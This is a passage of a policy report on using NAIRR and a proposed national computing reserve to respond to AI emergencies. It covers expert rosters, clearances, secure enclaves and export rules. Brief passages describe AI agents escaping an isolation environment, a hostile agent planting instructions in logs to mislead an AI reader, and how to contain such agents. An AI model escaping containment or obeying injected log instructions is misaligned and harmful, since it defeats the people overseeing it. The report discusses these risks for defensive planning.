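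Participants wanted the reserve's work between crises to include keeping lists of computers, contacts and existing agreements, helping agencies write new agreements, and explaining to officials what supercomputers can do. Cohen and Patel recommend regular, more detailed exercises that test the permissions each agency would need. They also recommend bringing in companies, universities and emergency managers. Neither scenario involved a fault in an AI system or tested whether a company would open its own product to outsiders. Participants said, however, that agencies with a duty to publish data would struggle to work with partners who needed secrecy.

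NAIRR appears once in the notes. In the gas-leak scenario, a participant listed "Academic compute resources via access to the NAIRR" among the things that could help. Nothing else in the public planning for the reserve comes as close to giving NAIRR an emergency role. The suggestion was written on a sticky note seven months after the pilot opened, and it was not included in the findings or recommendations. Another participant wrote that NSF owns no computers and so needs no authority to use them in a crisis. It is true that NSF owns none, but this also means it would need the universities' cooperation.

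### Whether anyone funded the reserve

The government paid for people to plan the reserve. The documents about it record no money for its computers.

Progress was slow after the 2021 plan. In July 2022, Parashar was still presenting the reserve's "Background and Vision" to federal computing specialists (*National Strategic Computing Reserve (NSCR)*, 2022). In November 2023, Hunter announced Ann Schwartz as the first manager of a pilot office (*CCC’s Ann Schwartz Embarks on New Journey at The White House*, 2023). Her job was to plan the office's structures, policies and processes and put the plan into effect, according to *Ann Schwartz*, a page from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Hazenbush describes the reserve as being in a one-year pilot (*Manish Parashar Receives the 2024 CRA Distinguished Service Award*).

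Cohen and Patel wrote in December 2024 that the reserve was "not yet an operational entity". Three months later, researchers, officials and company staff met near Washington for the DECIDE Workshop (2025), which found a "clear need to create and establish" it. Participants asked for investment in core computing, permanent teams with multi-year awards, and an organisation to coordinate the work. They suggested two exercises a year, twice the minimum in the 2021 plan, and thought these should test whether a response would take ten minutes or three months.

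NITRD lists the Army, the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and NSF among the pilot office's members. The only activities on the office's page are the 2024 exercise and the 2025 workshop. The SCI Institute's *DECIDE Workshop* page still describes the reserve in the future tense, but this is weak evidence that the reserve has yet to be set up, because the page was written to announce the 2025 meeting.

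These documents can't prove that the reserve received nothing, because an agency might have bought extra capacity under another budget heading. But people close to the project were still asking for its basic parts more than three years after the plan appeared. Emergency planners should not count on the reserve for computers unless an agency can name the machines.

### The reserve's parts and NAIRR's

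NAIRR developed separately from the reserve but now overlaps with much of it. The table compares the parts of the 2021 plan with what NAIRR has made public.

| Part of the reserve | Equivalent in NAIRR | Main gap for an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Providers from government, universities, companies and non-profits | University machines, the Argonne testbed, company credits and models | The Energy Department's large supercomputers |
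| Scientists who apply with proposals | More than 800 projects since 2024 | No route for urgent requests |
| Programme office | NAIRR Operations Center | No stated emergency duty |
| Triggers for starting and stopping | None published | Nobody has a defined power to activate NAIRR |
| Agreements with providers and agencies | Awards to universities and memoranda with companies | No published amounts or deadlines for emergencies |
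| Quick matching and account set-up | Matching committee, then one to three weeks for access | Accounts for responders in advance |
| Platform that joins the machines | Shared portal | Computing on demand from several providers |
| Secure access to private data | NAIRR Secure, which explores protected environments | Agreements with the companies that hold the data |
| Exercises at least once a year | None published | No test of the whole process |
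| Separate oversight body and advisory board | Steering committee of federal agencies in the pilot | No stated power to approve an activation |
| 20 per cent extra capacity | None published | Every urgent job displaces other work |

MeriTalk reports that the Operations Center will run the portal, train and support users, and collect researchers' suggestions for improving the service. The reserve's central office would do some of this too, but it would also write the triggers for activating the reserve and rehearse for crises. NSF could add those duties to the Operations Center for less than a new office would cost, because the Center already deals with the providers. The estimated $2 million a year for a separate office is a rough upper limit on the cost of adding them.

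Some gaps would be cheap to close. A few staff could write triggers, open accounts for likely responders and hold an exercise within a year. It would be harder to get providers, particularly companies, to promise to release a stated number of GPUs. The spare capacity would cost far more than everything else.

NAIRR also has resources that the 2021 plan left out. The plan was written mainly for simulations of viruses, storms and similar threats, so a team investigating a faulty AI model would find more of what it needed in NAIRR than in a general reserve built to the plan.

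### The people and centres in both

Many of the people who ran the consortium later worked on the reserve or NAIRR. Parashar led NSF's part in the consortium and the discussions between agencies about the reserve, and he co-chaired the NAIRR Task Force. Hazenbush says he spent his last six months at NSF working to establish NAIRR. He then helped organise the 2025 workshop while at the University of Utah.

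Kratsios, who accepted IBM's proposal in 2020, returned to the White House in 2025 to direct the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Darío Gil, who brought him the proposal and chaired the consortium's board, now runs the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. Together they know how to combine company and government computers quickly, and Gil has influence over the large computers that NAIRR lacks.

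The Texas and San Diego centres, which lead the Operations Center, were both members of the consortium. Dan Stanzione, the Texas centre's director, sat on the consortium's executive board and attended the 2025 workshop. Michael Norman, San Diego's former director, was on the NAIRR Task Force. UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* credits the centre with developing the pilot's portal. All of the five university centres that run NAIRR's H100s except Purdue appear on the consortium's membership list.

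These connections are useful in an emergency because people can get quick answers by telephoning colleagues they have worked with before. The organisers relied heavily on such contacts in 2020. Written arrangements are still needed, because people change jobs and political appointees leave with their administrations. The small number of people involved also weakens the evidence, since several of them ran the consortium, wrote its history, advised the White House on its successor and helped to write the plan. An outside evaluation of what the COVID-19 projects achieved would be a better guide to whether a standing reserve is worth paying for.

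### A virus compared with a failing model

Scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so any number of teams could study it at the same time without asking permission. Teams can study an open-weight model in the same way because its weights are public.

The developer of a proprietary model, however, decides who may study it. OpenAI admitted three outside investigators after the Hugging Face break-in, and a consortium with 50,000 GPUs would not have helped anyone else study the model. Even a willing company would probably prefer a few named experts on its own machines to a hundred university projects, if only to reduce the risk of theft.

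Publishing a finding about how the virus enters human cells helped everyone who was trying to stop it, but publishing a way round a model's safeguards could help attackers. The consortium's most convenient rule, accepting only publishable work, would therefore exclude some of the most urgent questions about a dangerous model.

The consortium let researchers choose their own questions. This suited the search for drugs, in which many teams could follow different ideas and only a few had to succeed. In its later phase, the consortium favoured projects that could have an effect within six months. If an official has to find out within days whether an AI model can attack a power company, one person needs to divide the tests among the teams, prevent duplication, and combine the results. Neither the consortium nor the 2021 plan assigned anyone that job, because both relied on users to submit proposals.

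Contributors might also be less willing to help in an AI emergency than they were in 2020. The pandemic threatened every member and none had caused it, whereas a contributor to NAIRR may have built the faulty model. Demand for GPUs is much higher now, so a week of free computing costs a provider more in lost business. Planners can't assume that a simple statement of intent would be enough.

The pandemic's more useful lessons for AI emergencies concern the problems that computers could not solve. Medical teams in 2020 had access to some of the fastest machines in the world but still lacked patient data and contact with people treating the disease. Investigators of a failing model could similarly lack its logs, and agreements made before the event would help in both cases. NAIRR could usefully require a company whose model is under investigation to leave the matching committee for that case.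 The company would still be obliged to supply logs and access.

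## The people the resource could call on

Most people connected with NAIRR work for universities, companies or other federal agencies, and NSF can't order them to help in an emergency. Roughly 80 to 200 of the 800 projects NAIRR has supported probably deal with the safety, security, testing or inner workings of AI models. Those teams could study an open-weight model without joining the government, but bringing them in for secret work would usually take months. A voluntary roster would make the right people easier to find, but it would be dependable only if volunteers, employers and agencies had agreed terms and practised together beforehand.

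### Four groups with different employers

An emergency team would first need the staff of the computing centres, who can open accounts, get a large model running on their own machines and find out why a job has failed. Universities employ nearly all of them. Of the Operations Center's five leaders, four work at San Diego and one at the Texas centre, according to Bruch. Centre managers can reassign staff, so agreements with a few universities would cover most of this group. According to AIwire, San Diego's staff have also supported NAIRR teams on NVIDIA's cloud by tuning the systems, monitoring performance and finding the best way to run each project.

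The research teams know more about how AI models fail. Their members are professors, students and other university staff, with some from non-profits and small companies. In its first call for proposals, the NAIRR Pilot asked project leaders for two short progress updates and a three-page final report, but not for help in a crisis. These teams already know how to use a national machine, which gives them an advantage over other academics. Gil and Jha found that moving from a laboratory's own cluster to a national one takes substantial learning, and that many AI researchers don't think it's worth the effort. They also describe one conference deadline after another, so an emergency could easily come in a week when a student's career depends on finishing a paper.

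Companies lend people as well as machines, through pledges of staff time and the Deep Partnerships scheme. Red Hat Research's *NSF NAIRR Deep Partnership Program Projects* describes a project at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute that aims to turn a tool for analysing measurements over time into an agent that can also control a system. Engineers who support such work could help responders run a model for many users at once. But their employer pays them and would probably recall them if its own products were failing.

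The government can most easily direct specialists in partner agencies, because those agencies can reassign them without hiring anyone. NIST has a few evaluators at CAISI, DARPA has a programme for testing AI-enabled battlefield systems, and the Energy Department's laboratories study AI alongside nuclear, chemical and biological threats. But NSF has no authority over these people, and their agencies might need them for their own part of the response.

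### Counting the safety projects

NAIRR's first call, in early 2024, favoured work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". It invited projects on testing AI systems, improving their reliability, making them easier to interpret, defending them against attack and ensuring they obey safety guarantees. MeriTalk reported that 35 projects won access in that round. Their subjects included language-model safety, but also permafrost, aquatic science and farm pests (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2024). Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists a wider range of priorities for later calls, including cancer treatment, manufacturing and climate. The share of safety projects has therefore probably fallen since the first round.

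NAIRR posts each project's abstract, but NSF's published totals don't divide the projects by subject. The estimate of 80 to 200 includes only projects whose main purpose is to test, secure or explain AI models themselves. It leaves out a project that uses AI to identify pests, even though the team has to test its model. Some projects are hard to classify. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* describes a Florida team building "reliable and secure" models to replace slow parts of scientific simulations. That project is partly safety work and partly a way to speed up science.

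Three of the five projects in NSF's two-year account qualify (60 per cent), but only one of the seven subjects that San Diego listed does (14 per cent). Both organisations chose their examples for publicity, and San Diego's came from the round that favoured safety. The true share is probably much closer to the lower figure. My guess is 10 to 25 per cent, or 80 to 200 of 800 projects, based on short descriptions rather than a count of the abstracts.

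A better count would be easy to make. *Trust Issues*, a Federation of American Scientists study of NSF's spending on trustworthy AI, sorted 100 random abstracts from each year into categories such as interpretability, robustness and privacy. If 15 of 100 random NAIRR abstracts qualified, the estimate would be 120 projects, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 52 either way. One person could read all 800 abstracts in 40 hours, at three minutes each, which would remove the sampling error.

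### What some of these teams can do

The Cornell group that studied knots built a test called KnotGym, in which they showed several AI systems pictures of ropes and asked them to tie, untie or rearrange the knots. The systems did well at simple untying and got worse as the knots became more complex. The group knows how to design tasks of increasing difficulty and find the point at which a model fails. CAISI would want to find that point for a new model's hacking ability, though it would need security experts to write the tasks.

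The Louisiana team's work on attacks against coding assistants is closer to a real incident. The team built a tool called MalInstructCoder for this work. People with this experience would know what signs to look for if officials suspected that someone had tampered with a widely used assistant.

A University of Utah group studies compression, which shrinks a model so that it can run on smaller hardware. The university says the project received 20,000 hours on Delta to compare techniques, and NCSA describes doctoral students checking whether compressed language models remain accurate, reliable and robust. Responders short of GPUs would want these results. Storing a trillion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter instead of one byte cuts it from 1,000 GB to 500 GB, which fits on seven 80 GB GPUs in one machine. But the compressed model might not show the original's dangerous behaviour,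 so a test that finds no problem could be misleading.

The National Deep Inference Fabric is a Northeastern University service for studying models' internals. Researchers record the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it answers a question, then change some of them and see whether the answer changes. If switching off one pattern in these numbers stops a model from writing attack code, the pattern probably helps to cause that behaviour. The service is shared, so teams don't have to load the whole model themselves.

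In an emergency, the Fabric's staff might be as useful as its software, because few people have run these studies on large models for other researchers. The staff would still need the failing model's weights. In 2026 NSF mostly described what researchers "will be able" to do with the Fabric, so an agency should ask now which models it can already handle and how long adding another takes.

### What NAIRR knows about its users

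NAIRR has already collected much of the information needed for a register of experts. In its first call, it asked applicants for their team's qualifications and the systems they had recently used. It also asked for the citizenship of members who needed accounts, because some machines were at restricted federal sites. All project leaders were to join a mailing list.

Neither the call nor Bruch's account of the Operations Center describes a searchable register of skills or an on-call rota. An official could find a likely expert by reading the abstracts, but the abstracts wouldn't show whether that person was free, willing or allowed to help. Applicants also gave their details to get computer time, so NAIRR should ask their permission before using the details for anything else.

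### Hiring experts takes months

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, examines how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Institute for Law & AI, and Cambridge ERA, which runs research fellowships. They interviewed officials and outside specialists and concluded that most of the necessary expertise lies outside government. The report compares three ways to hire these experts quickly.

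| Route | Who can serve | Who pays | Time to hire | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities and non-profits, but not companies | The agency, the employer or both | Usually three to six months, sometimes a year | The employer can withdraw the person at any time |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone with the right expertise | The agency, up to a rate of about $163,000 a year, unless the expert waives pay | Possibly fast, but internal reviews can cause delays | The expert can't do the work of regular employees |
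| Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules | Depends on the exception | The agency | Weeks or months | Some appointments last only 30 to 60 days |

The first route excludes companies such as Anthropic and Google, which employ many of the best-qualified people. This is less of a problem for NAIRR than for the government's wider search for talent, because most of NAIRR's researchers and centre staff work for universities. An agency could sign agreements with those universities now and call people in only when it needed them.

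Security clearances take longer still. O'Brien and colleagues say a Secret clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict interim holders so tightly that they can do little useful work. Agencies also differ in how they treat past drug use. People who aren't US citizens can't get a clearance at all, and most AI specialists with doctorates in the United States were born abroad, though some have since become citizens.

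These delays matter less for work that isn't secret. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents in July did so without becoming federal employees. A university team could likewise test an open-weight model on DeltaAI while staying on the university's payroll. Its members would need a federal appointment or a clearance mainly to work inside an agency or see classified evidence.

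### The proposed National AI Reserve Corps

O'Brien and colleagues make six recommendations and think that only one, a National AI Reserve Corps, might be enough by itself. A permanent office would recruit experts from companies, universities and non-profits, and get them cleared before any crisis. They would keep their ordinary jobs until the office called them. During service they would be Special Government Employees, a temporary status with somewhat lighter conflict-of-interest rules and a normal limit of 130 days a year. Their jobs would be protected like those of military reservists, and O'Brien and colleagues encourage employers to make up any lost pay where the law allows.

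The corps would practise perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside large AI conferences that many members already attend. Former officials warned that civilian reserves are prone to confusion, because members come from different institutions and may not know who is in charge.

The report considers the White House, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and NIST as possible homes for the corps, but not NSF. Each has a drawback. For example, some researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less willing to work for Homeland Security, partly because they object to its work. NSF has better relations with universities, but no experience of running emergency responses. NAIRR could sensibly help find and train people, while another agency handles their security clearances and commands them.

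### What a NAIRR roster would need

A volunteer roster could be much smaller than the reserve corps. Each volunteer would agree to terms covering which skills to list, how they can be reached at night, how many days they would serve and whether they would accept secret work. Students need particular care because they might find it hard to refuse a professor who had volunteered the whole laboratory.

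Employers would have to promise to release people, which is probably the hardest condition to secure. A university might need its own AI experts in the same emergency, and one academic told O'Brien and colleagues that universities can be reluctant to grant leave for government service even in ordinary times. A university could agree in writing to release a few people for up to ten days, with substitutes to cover their teaching. NSF could also make such a promise a condition of new awards. AI Forge, a university forum on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, is one possible place to try this. DARPA and NSF announced it in June, with projects worth $750,000 to $3 million (Griffin, 2026, *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*).

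Paying 20 experts for ten days would cost little. At a salary of $163,000 a year, each expert costs about $630 per working day, so the total would be roughly $125,000 before travel and overheads. Companies pay their leading researchers many times that rate, but one who volunteered might accept the lower pay for ten days.

The organisers would have to check for conflicts of interest twice. When people join, they would declare shares, consulting work, grants and job offers. When an emergency begins, the organisers would check those declarations for ties to the company whose model had failed. Gil and Jha report that some professors spend a day a week or more working in industry. A professor who works for that company may know the model better than anyone else on the roster, and might still be able to explain how it works without helping to judge who was at fault.

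Finally, volunteers would need to practise with the people they would work with in an emergency. A drill could give a team an unfamiliar open-weight model on Friday evening and ask for its first findings by Sunday. The organisers would find problems such as expired accounts and volunteers who didn't know where to send the results.

### Whether a contact list would be enough

A list of names and telephone numbers would help at the start of an emergency, when officials mostly need advice. A half-hour call with someone who has already studied the model could save them a day of testing the wrong thing, and the expert would need no government appointment or security clearance. The government has no complete database of its own cleared AI security specialists, according to O'Brien and colleagues, and agencies often don't know what skills the others have. The Operations Center could make a first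 list from existing records in a few weeks, once people had agreed to be on it.

The list would soon go out of date, because doctoral students graduate and researchers change jobs. Homeland Security hired about 50 people for its AI Corps in 2024, and a number of them had left by the time O'Brien and colleagues wrote. In a large emergency, several agencies might ask the same few experts for help at the same time as those experts' own employers.

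Suppose that 120 teams have relevant skills and half of them offer one volunteer each, giving 60 volunteers. If two-thirds of their employers agree, 40 remain, and conflict checks might remove ten of those. If a third of the rest can start the same day, the government has ten people. These figures are all assumptions, but NAIRR could easily measure the last fraction by messaging its volunteers one Saturday without warning and counting how many replied within four hours.

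## Handling secret, sensitive or dangerous material

NAIRR's university machines suit work that can be public from the start, such as testing an open-weight model. They are poorly suited to holding a company's unreleased weights or running an AI agent that attacks other computers, and classified information can't go on them at all. NAIRR Secure, the part of the programme for restricted data, has concentrated on medical records. Its methods would help analysts read a victim's private logs, but would need more work to protect a large secret model or contain a hostile agent.

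### What analysts would have to protect

The table lists five kinds of material that analysts might load onto a computer in an AI emergency. An unpatched flaw is a software weakness that its maker has not yet fixed.

| Material | What could go wrong | Protection it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A company's unreleased weights | Someone copies them, and the company can't get them back | Encryption, very few users, tight limits on data leaving the machine |
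| Private user logs | Outsiders read people's conversations, passwords or medical details | Removal of names where possible, access for named analysts only, checks on what leaves |
| Details of an unpatched flaw | Attackers use the flaw before the maker repairs it | A small group, encrypted storage, an agreed date for publication |
| Classified information | A foreign government learns what US agencies know, or how they know it | An approved secret facility and staff with security clearances |
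| A hostile agent | The agent breaks into outside systems | No route to the internet, imitation targets, a way to cut the power |

Large files are easier to guard than small ones. Suppose a centre limits data leaving a protected machine to one megabit a second, which is plenty for written results. Copying out the 1,000 GB of the trillion-parameter example would take about 93 days, or 46 if a thief first compressed the weights to half their size. But the limit would not protect a list of passwords from a log or the description of an unpatched flaw, which may fit in a paragraph. Someone has to read whatever leaves the machine to catch those.

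### Why shared supercomputers are hard to secure

Universities build supercomputers for hundreds of people at many institutions to use at once. Users typically log in through the same few computers, keep their files on shared storage and install their own software. File permissions normally stop one team from reading another's work, but the centre's administrators can read nearly everything, and so can an intruder who gains their access. Thieves could also use the fast connections that researchers need to copy data out quickly. A 10-gigabit link could transfer the trillion-parameter model into or out of the centre in 13 minutes.

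Specialists are still working on these weaknesses. NIST's *5th High Performance Computing Security Workshop Final Agenda* (2025) includes talks on encrypting a supercomputer's internal network without slowing it down, encrypted computing with GPUs, and "zero trust", in which a system checks every request, even one from inside its own network. At SC25, a supercomputing conference, organisers from the Energy Department and Oak Ridge ran a session on the risks of putting sensitive data and AI models on supercomputers. They counted technical faults, human behaviour and policy among the risks.

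In May 2020, intruders broke into ARCHER, Britain's national academic supercomputer, at the University of Edinburgh. The operators closed access on 11 May, and for more than a week researchers couldn't log in or submit new work. All users had to replace their passwords and digital login keys. Centres in Germany and Switzerland also took machines offline that month. Security staff at EGI, a European federation of computing centres, reported at the time that attackers were using stolen logins to move between academic centres and were mining cryptocurrency on the processors.

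Those attackers seem to have wanted computing time more than secrets, but someone who can run a mining program can often search for valuable files too. Many American researchers have accounts at several centres, so one stolen login might give access to more than one of NAIRR's machines. If a similar attack happened during an AI emergency, a shutdown as long as ARCHER's would last longer than the three days CAISI had in the earlier example.

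### What the Task Force recommended

The NAIRR Task Force warned in 2023 that AI research was "a high-value target" and proposed separate rules for the resource's open and secure zones. The open zone would follow practices that academic computing centres had developed over two decades, with one login for all its machines. The secure zone would consist of one or more enclaves, which are walled-off groups of computers with their own rules about who and what may enter or leave.

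A specialised provider would run the secure zone and monitor its security. If a data owner required an "authorization to operate" (an official decision that a system is safe enough to use), the provider would have to obtain it. Getting one can take months, so an agency would want it in place before an emergency.

The NAIRR Task Force also recommended the Five Safes, a set of rules common in research on confidential data:

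- Safe projects: reviewers approve each project before it starts.
- Safe people: users sign security agreements, complete training and accept monitoring.
- Safe settings: a central platform manages the computers and their protections.
- Safe data: the provider guards against leaks and against anyone working out whom a record describes.
- Safe outputs: staff check and control what users take away.

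Most of this would work for crisis analysis too. The rule on data is the hardest to apply, because analysts need to study the dangerous part of a model, so nobody can remove it before sharing the model the way a hospital removes patients' names from its records.

### What NAIRR Secure has done so far

According to Columbia University, the NAIRR Secure pilot, under the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department, was to gather examples of protected computing and privacy tools, look for ways to combine sensitive data safely, and work out what a future NAIRR Secure would need. It was also to study how the protected and open parts of NAIRR could share software.

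Most of the contributions concern health. NIH runs a protected collection of patient records called N3C, which began in 2020 as the National COVID Cohort Collaborative and now covers other diseases. NSF lists Palantir's software and computing hours as support for N3C's expansion. Datavant, a health-data company, pledged $2.6 million in tools and staff time, and says it will help connect N3C with a separate NIH collection of medical images without revealing patients' identities. The Regenstrief Institute offers large sets of clinical records. The Department of Veterans Affairs is looking for health projects that would serve veterans.

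The National Secure Data Service's computing environment is broader. Dahan and colleagues describe it as an enclave for statistical analysis of federal data, but don't say how many GPUs it has. NSF notes in its entry for the Energy Department that the department leads NAIRR Secure, but doesn't name a protected machine. An emergency team should therefore ask the department which protected machines the team could use, and whether they have the 16 GPUs that a trillion-parameter model needs.

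A few projects elsewhere in NAIRR have done similar work. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for studying data without its owner handing it over, describes two in *Two Years In*. A Concordia University Wisconsin team finished a study of student retention using legally protected records from more than one institution. An Indiana University team has approval to build a small model that removes identifying details from medical notes. OpenMined says the "overwhelming majority" of the proposals it receives involve healthcare data. The first 35 NAIRR projects included one on safeguarding patient data, according to Vanderbilt University's *Novel approach to safeguard patient data included among NSF-led National AI Research* (2024).

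NSF's page lists NAIRR Secure's aims and contributors but no results. NIH is still developing its own rules, and in December 2025 it asked for comments on a common policy for controlled-access data, intended to protect the people the data describe (NIH, 2025). None of this work was meant to protect an AI company's property or to stop software from escaping.

### Applying health-data methods to an AI emergency

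Private logs are the closest match to the medical records in N3C, because both contain details about people. Before anyone can use N3C, an official authorized to sign for their institution must enter into an agreement with NIH, according to *The N3C governance ecosystem*. *Real-world effectiveness of early nirmatrelvir/ritonavir initiation after COVID-19 diagnosis in outpatient setting*, a drug study that used the enclave, describes how researchers then complete training and request access to the data. A university could sign a similar agreement for incident logs now and add named analysts when an emergency begins.

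Some privacy methods would damage the evidence. Hospitals that contribute to N3C can shift the dates in each patient's record by a random amount, which does little harm to many medical studies. But investigators of an AI agent need to know the order in which it acted and moved between systems. That order would be much harder to reconstruct from several victims' logs if the times in each log were shifted by a different amount.

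*The N3C governance ecosystem* and the drug study deal with people using data, whereas a log from an attack may have been written partly by the attacker. A hostile agent could leave instructions in its log to mislead the AI model that analysts use to read it. *NVAITC AI Scientist* (2026) describes a design that could limit the damage. Its agents work near medical data without direct access to it. An intermediary controls access, the system keeps an auditable record, and a scientist supervises each stage. The example is a study of the genetics of high blood pressure in which the agent is supposed to be helpful, and an agent trying to escape would be a much harder test.

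The best guide to protecting model weights may be work on dangerous biological data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends isolated machines with no incoming internet connections, control over which software users install, secure access to GPUs and multi-factor authentication. Institutions would also sign agreements limiting what their researchers could do. These measures would help protect weights from outsiders, but a company might also worry about the centre's own administrators.

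Trusted execution environments could address part of that worry. These are protected areas of a processor that keep data encrypted or hidden even from the people who run the machine. The Indiana team is using them, but with a compact model. Using them with a trillion-parameter model spread over 16 GPUs is harder, because the system must also protect data moving between GPUs and between machines.

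OpenMined also offers ways to test a model on private questions without revealing them. CAISI could use something similar to keep its test questions from the developer, who might otherwise train the next model on them. This would suit ordinary testing but would be less useful for studying a model's internals, since analysts would need to see the weights or calculations directly.

Setting aside 16 GPUs would take about 1 per cent of NAIRR's 1,360 H100s, but this is a small part of the work. Internet2's *Secure Research Environments Series* reports that most universities build their enclaves as self-contained systems, which researchers enter through a remote desktop or a private network connection. One institution nearly lost such a connection because its networking team didn't know the enclave depended on it. Universities that run enclaves treat them as a lasting commitment, with documents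 and equipment to keep up to date.

Containing a hostile agent requires different protections from those of a health-data enclave, which mainly keeps outsiders out and checks what approved users take away. The agent is already inside, and blocking incoming connections doesn't stop it from sending commands to another computer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI had built to isolate them. To study such an agent, staff would need a machine with no outside connection and copies of the systems the agent might attack, and they would have to plan on it trying to escape. A university could do this with a small separate cluster, since disconnecting a whole supercomputer would cut off its other users.

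### Rules on publication and export

NAIRR requires teams to publish their results but leaves them some discretion over other products, such as code and data. Columbia University says teams should release these as far as possible. A team might therefore report that a model can attack a power company and withhold the code for the attack, but it could not promise to keep the finding itself secret.

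An application to NAIRR could itself reveal sensitive information. In its 2024 instructions, the NAIRR Pilot told applicants to leave out proprietary information because staff from several sites would read the proposals. Applicants still had to declare any export-controlled software, private datasets or health information, and Dahan and colleagues listed similar declarations in January 2026. Teams that expected to produce commercial inventions were to deal directly with a computing centre that could accept them. An agency with a secret model would probably also have to go directly to a centre instead of applying through NAIRR.

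Export law can apply even if nothing leaves the country. The government generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident or has similar protection. The administration put export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026, so a laboratory with foreign students might need a licence before working with such a model's weights.

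University research usually avoids export controls through an exemption for fundamental research, meaning work whose results researchers ordinarily publish. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, says the exemption often ends when the work becomes proprietary. Carnegie Mellon University's *Export Compliance Questions Upon Award* says researchers must intend to publish to qualify. A team that agreed to keep its findings secret could therefore lose the exemption. The exemption covers the results of research, so it might not cover model weights that a company supplied. Stony Brook University's *Export-Controlled Information* notes that proprietary information isn't automatically export-controlled, so the university would have to check each case.

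Under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research should stay as unrestricted as possible, and classification is the only appropriate way to control it for national security. The National Academies observe that a newer category, controlled unclassified information, has blurred the line between classified and unrestricted research. It covers government information that isn't classified but that law or policy still requires to be protected. CAISI's unpublished test results could well fall into this category.

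The universities behind NAIRR's machines handle such restrictions differently:

- The University of Pittsburgh, which runs the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center jointly with Carnegie Mellon, requires an environment that meets a federal security standard called NIST 800-171. Projects also need a control plan and training for all staff, according to University of Pittsburgh's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*.
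- UT Austin's *Controlled Research Support Program* directs researchers to approved environments and helps them write a control plan. It urges them to identify controlled information at the proposal or award stage, to avoid delays and unplanned costs.
- The University of California, home of the San Diego centre, may not accept limits on publication or on foreign researchers in a research award. Its employees may not agree to such limits privately either, according to University of California's *Identify and Safeguard Controlled Information*.

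The two centres that lead the Operations Center work under quite different rules. An agency would probably find it easier to place controlled work with UT Austin, though the approved environment there might not be one of the Texas centre's supercomputers. The San Diego centre could still contribute to the public part of an investigation.

### Where each task could go

The table roughly divides the work of an AI emergency. Work in the first row could go through NAIRR's current system once a team had computing time.

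| Where | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|
| NAIRR's open machines | Testing open-weight models with public questions, examining their internals, checking repairs to them, and modelling effects on outside systems with public data |
| A protected enclave | Reading private logs, running secret test questions, studying unpatched flaws, and testing a company's weights if the company agrees and the enclave is strong enough |
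| The developer, the Energy Department or CAISI's classified arrangements | Anything classified, live agents that may attack outside systems, detailed tests on nuclear weapons, and unreleased weights that the developer won't let out |

A task can become more sensitive while a team is working on it. Researchers testing an open-weight model on DeltaAI might discover that it has found a new vulnerability in hospital software. They should stop the job, tell the software's maker, and move the details to a protected system. They would also have to remove copies from shared storage and backups, which can be difficult if the centre's software has already copied the files automatically. Teams should agree before they start who can stop a job and whom they will tell.

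### The argument for working openly

Secrecy also has drawbacks, and it has little benefit for open-weight models. Attackers can study a released model on their own computers, so putting the defenders' copy in an enclave would slow the defenders' work without keeping the weights from attackers.

If analysts work openly, other teams can check their findings. Teams can confirm that they are starting with the same model by comparing a short code calculated from its files, which changes if the files do. If a team in Illinois finds that the model can carry out an attack and a team in Texas can't reproduce the result, they can compare their instructions and tools the same day. METR's investigators didn't have this help in July, because outsiders without the transcripts couldn't look for mistakes made by the AI that read them.

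Open work also lets people without clearances, including many foreign researchers, take part. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, has warned that new restrictions on the results of fundamental research would do significant harm. Its later report, *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise*, recalls that warning and stresses the country's need for foreign scientific talent. JASON was concerned with ordinary research, so its warning applies less strongly to a secret that a team keeps for two weeks while someone repairs a flaw.

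Findings about a public model can still be dangerous. If a team discovers which questions make a model explain how to produce a pathogen, publishing those questions would help people who have the model but haven't found them. The team could publish its conclusion and scoring method, and give the questions only to CAISI and the developer. Holding the questions back is useful only if defenders use the time to strengthen safeguards, such as the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders.

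## Funding and the authority to redirect the resource

NAIRR has run since 2024 on existing agency budgets and company donations, and Congress has not yet passed the bill that would write it into law. NSF's $35 million award for the Operations Center pays for staff, planning and a web portal over five years, but not for supercomputers. No single official appears to have the power to redirect the whole resource to an AI emergency. NSF can make requests of the university centres and attach conditions to their awards, the Energy Department can direct its own machines, and companies can refuse requests. Congress could add an emergency clause to the pending bill, but NSF could start without one.

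### The money since 2024

The NAIRR Task Force estimated that the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. The pilot began without funding on that scale. *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that Tess deBlanc-Knowles of NSF told a House hearing in February 2024 that agencies were paying for the pilot from existing resources, with contributions from industry. An Oak Ridge official told the same hearing that the Energy Department had in effect donated several extra months of Summit, with no additional money to run it.

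NAIRR's costs are therefore spread across many awards, and the clearest yearly figures are for NSF as a whole. A US fiscal year begins in October and is named for the year in which it ends.

- Fiscal 2024: NSF launched the pilot in January with money it already had.
- Fiscal 2025: NSF had about $9.1 billion, judging by figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. NAIRR was still neither fully authorised nor fully funded, according to Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025), in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, a paper for the Computing Research Association.
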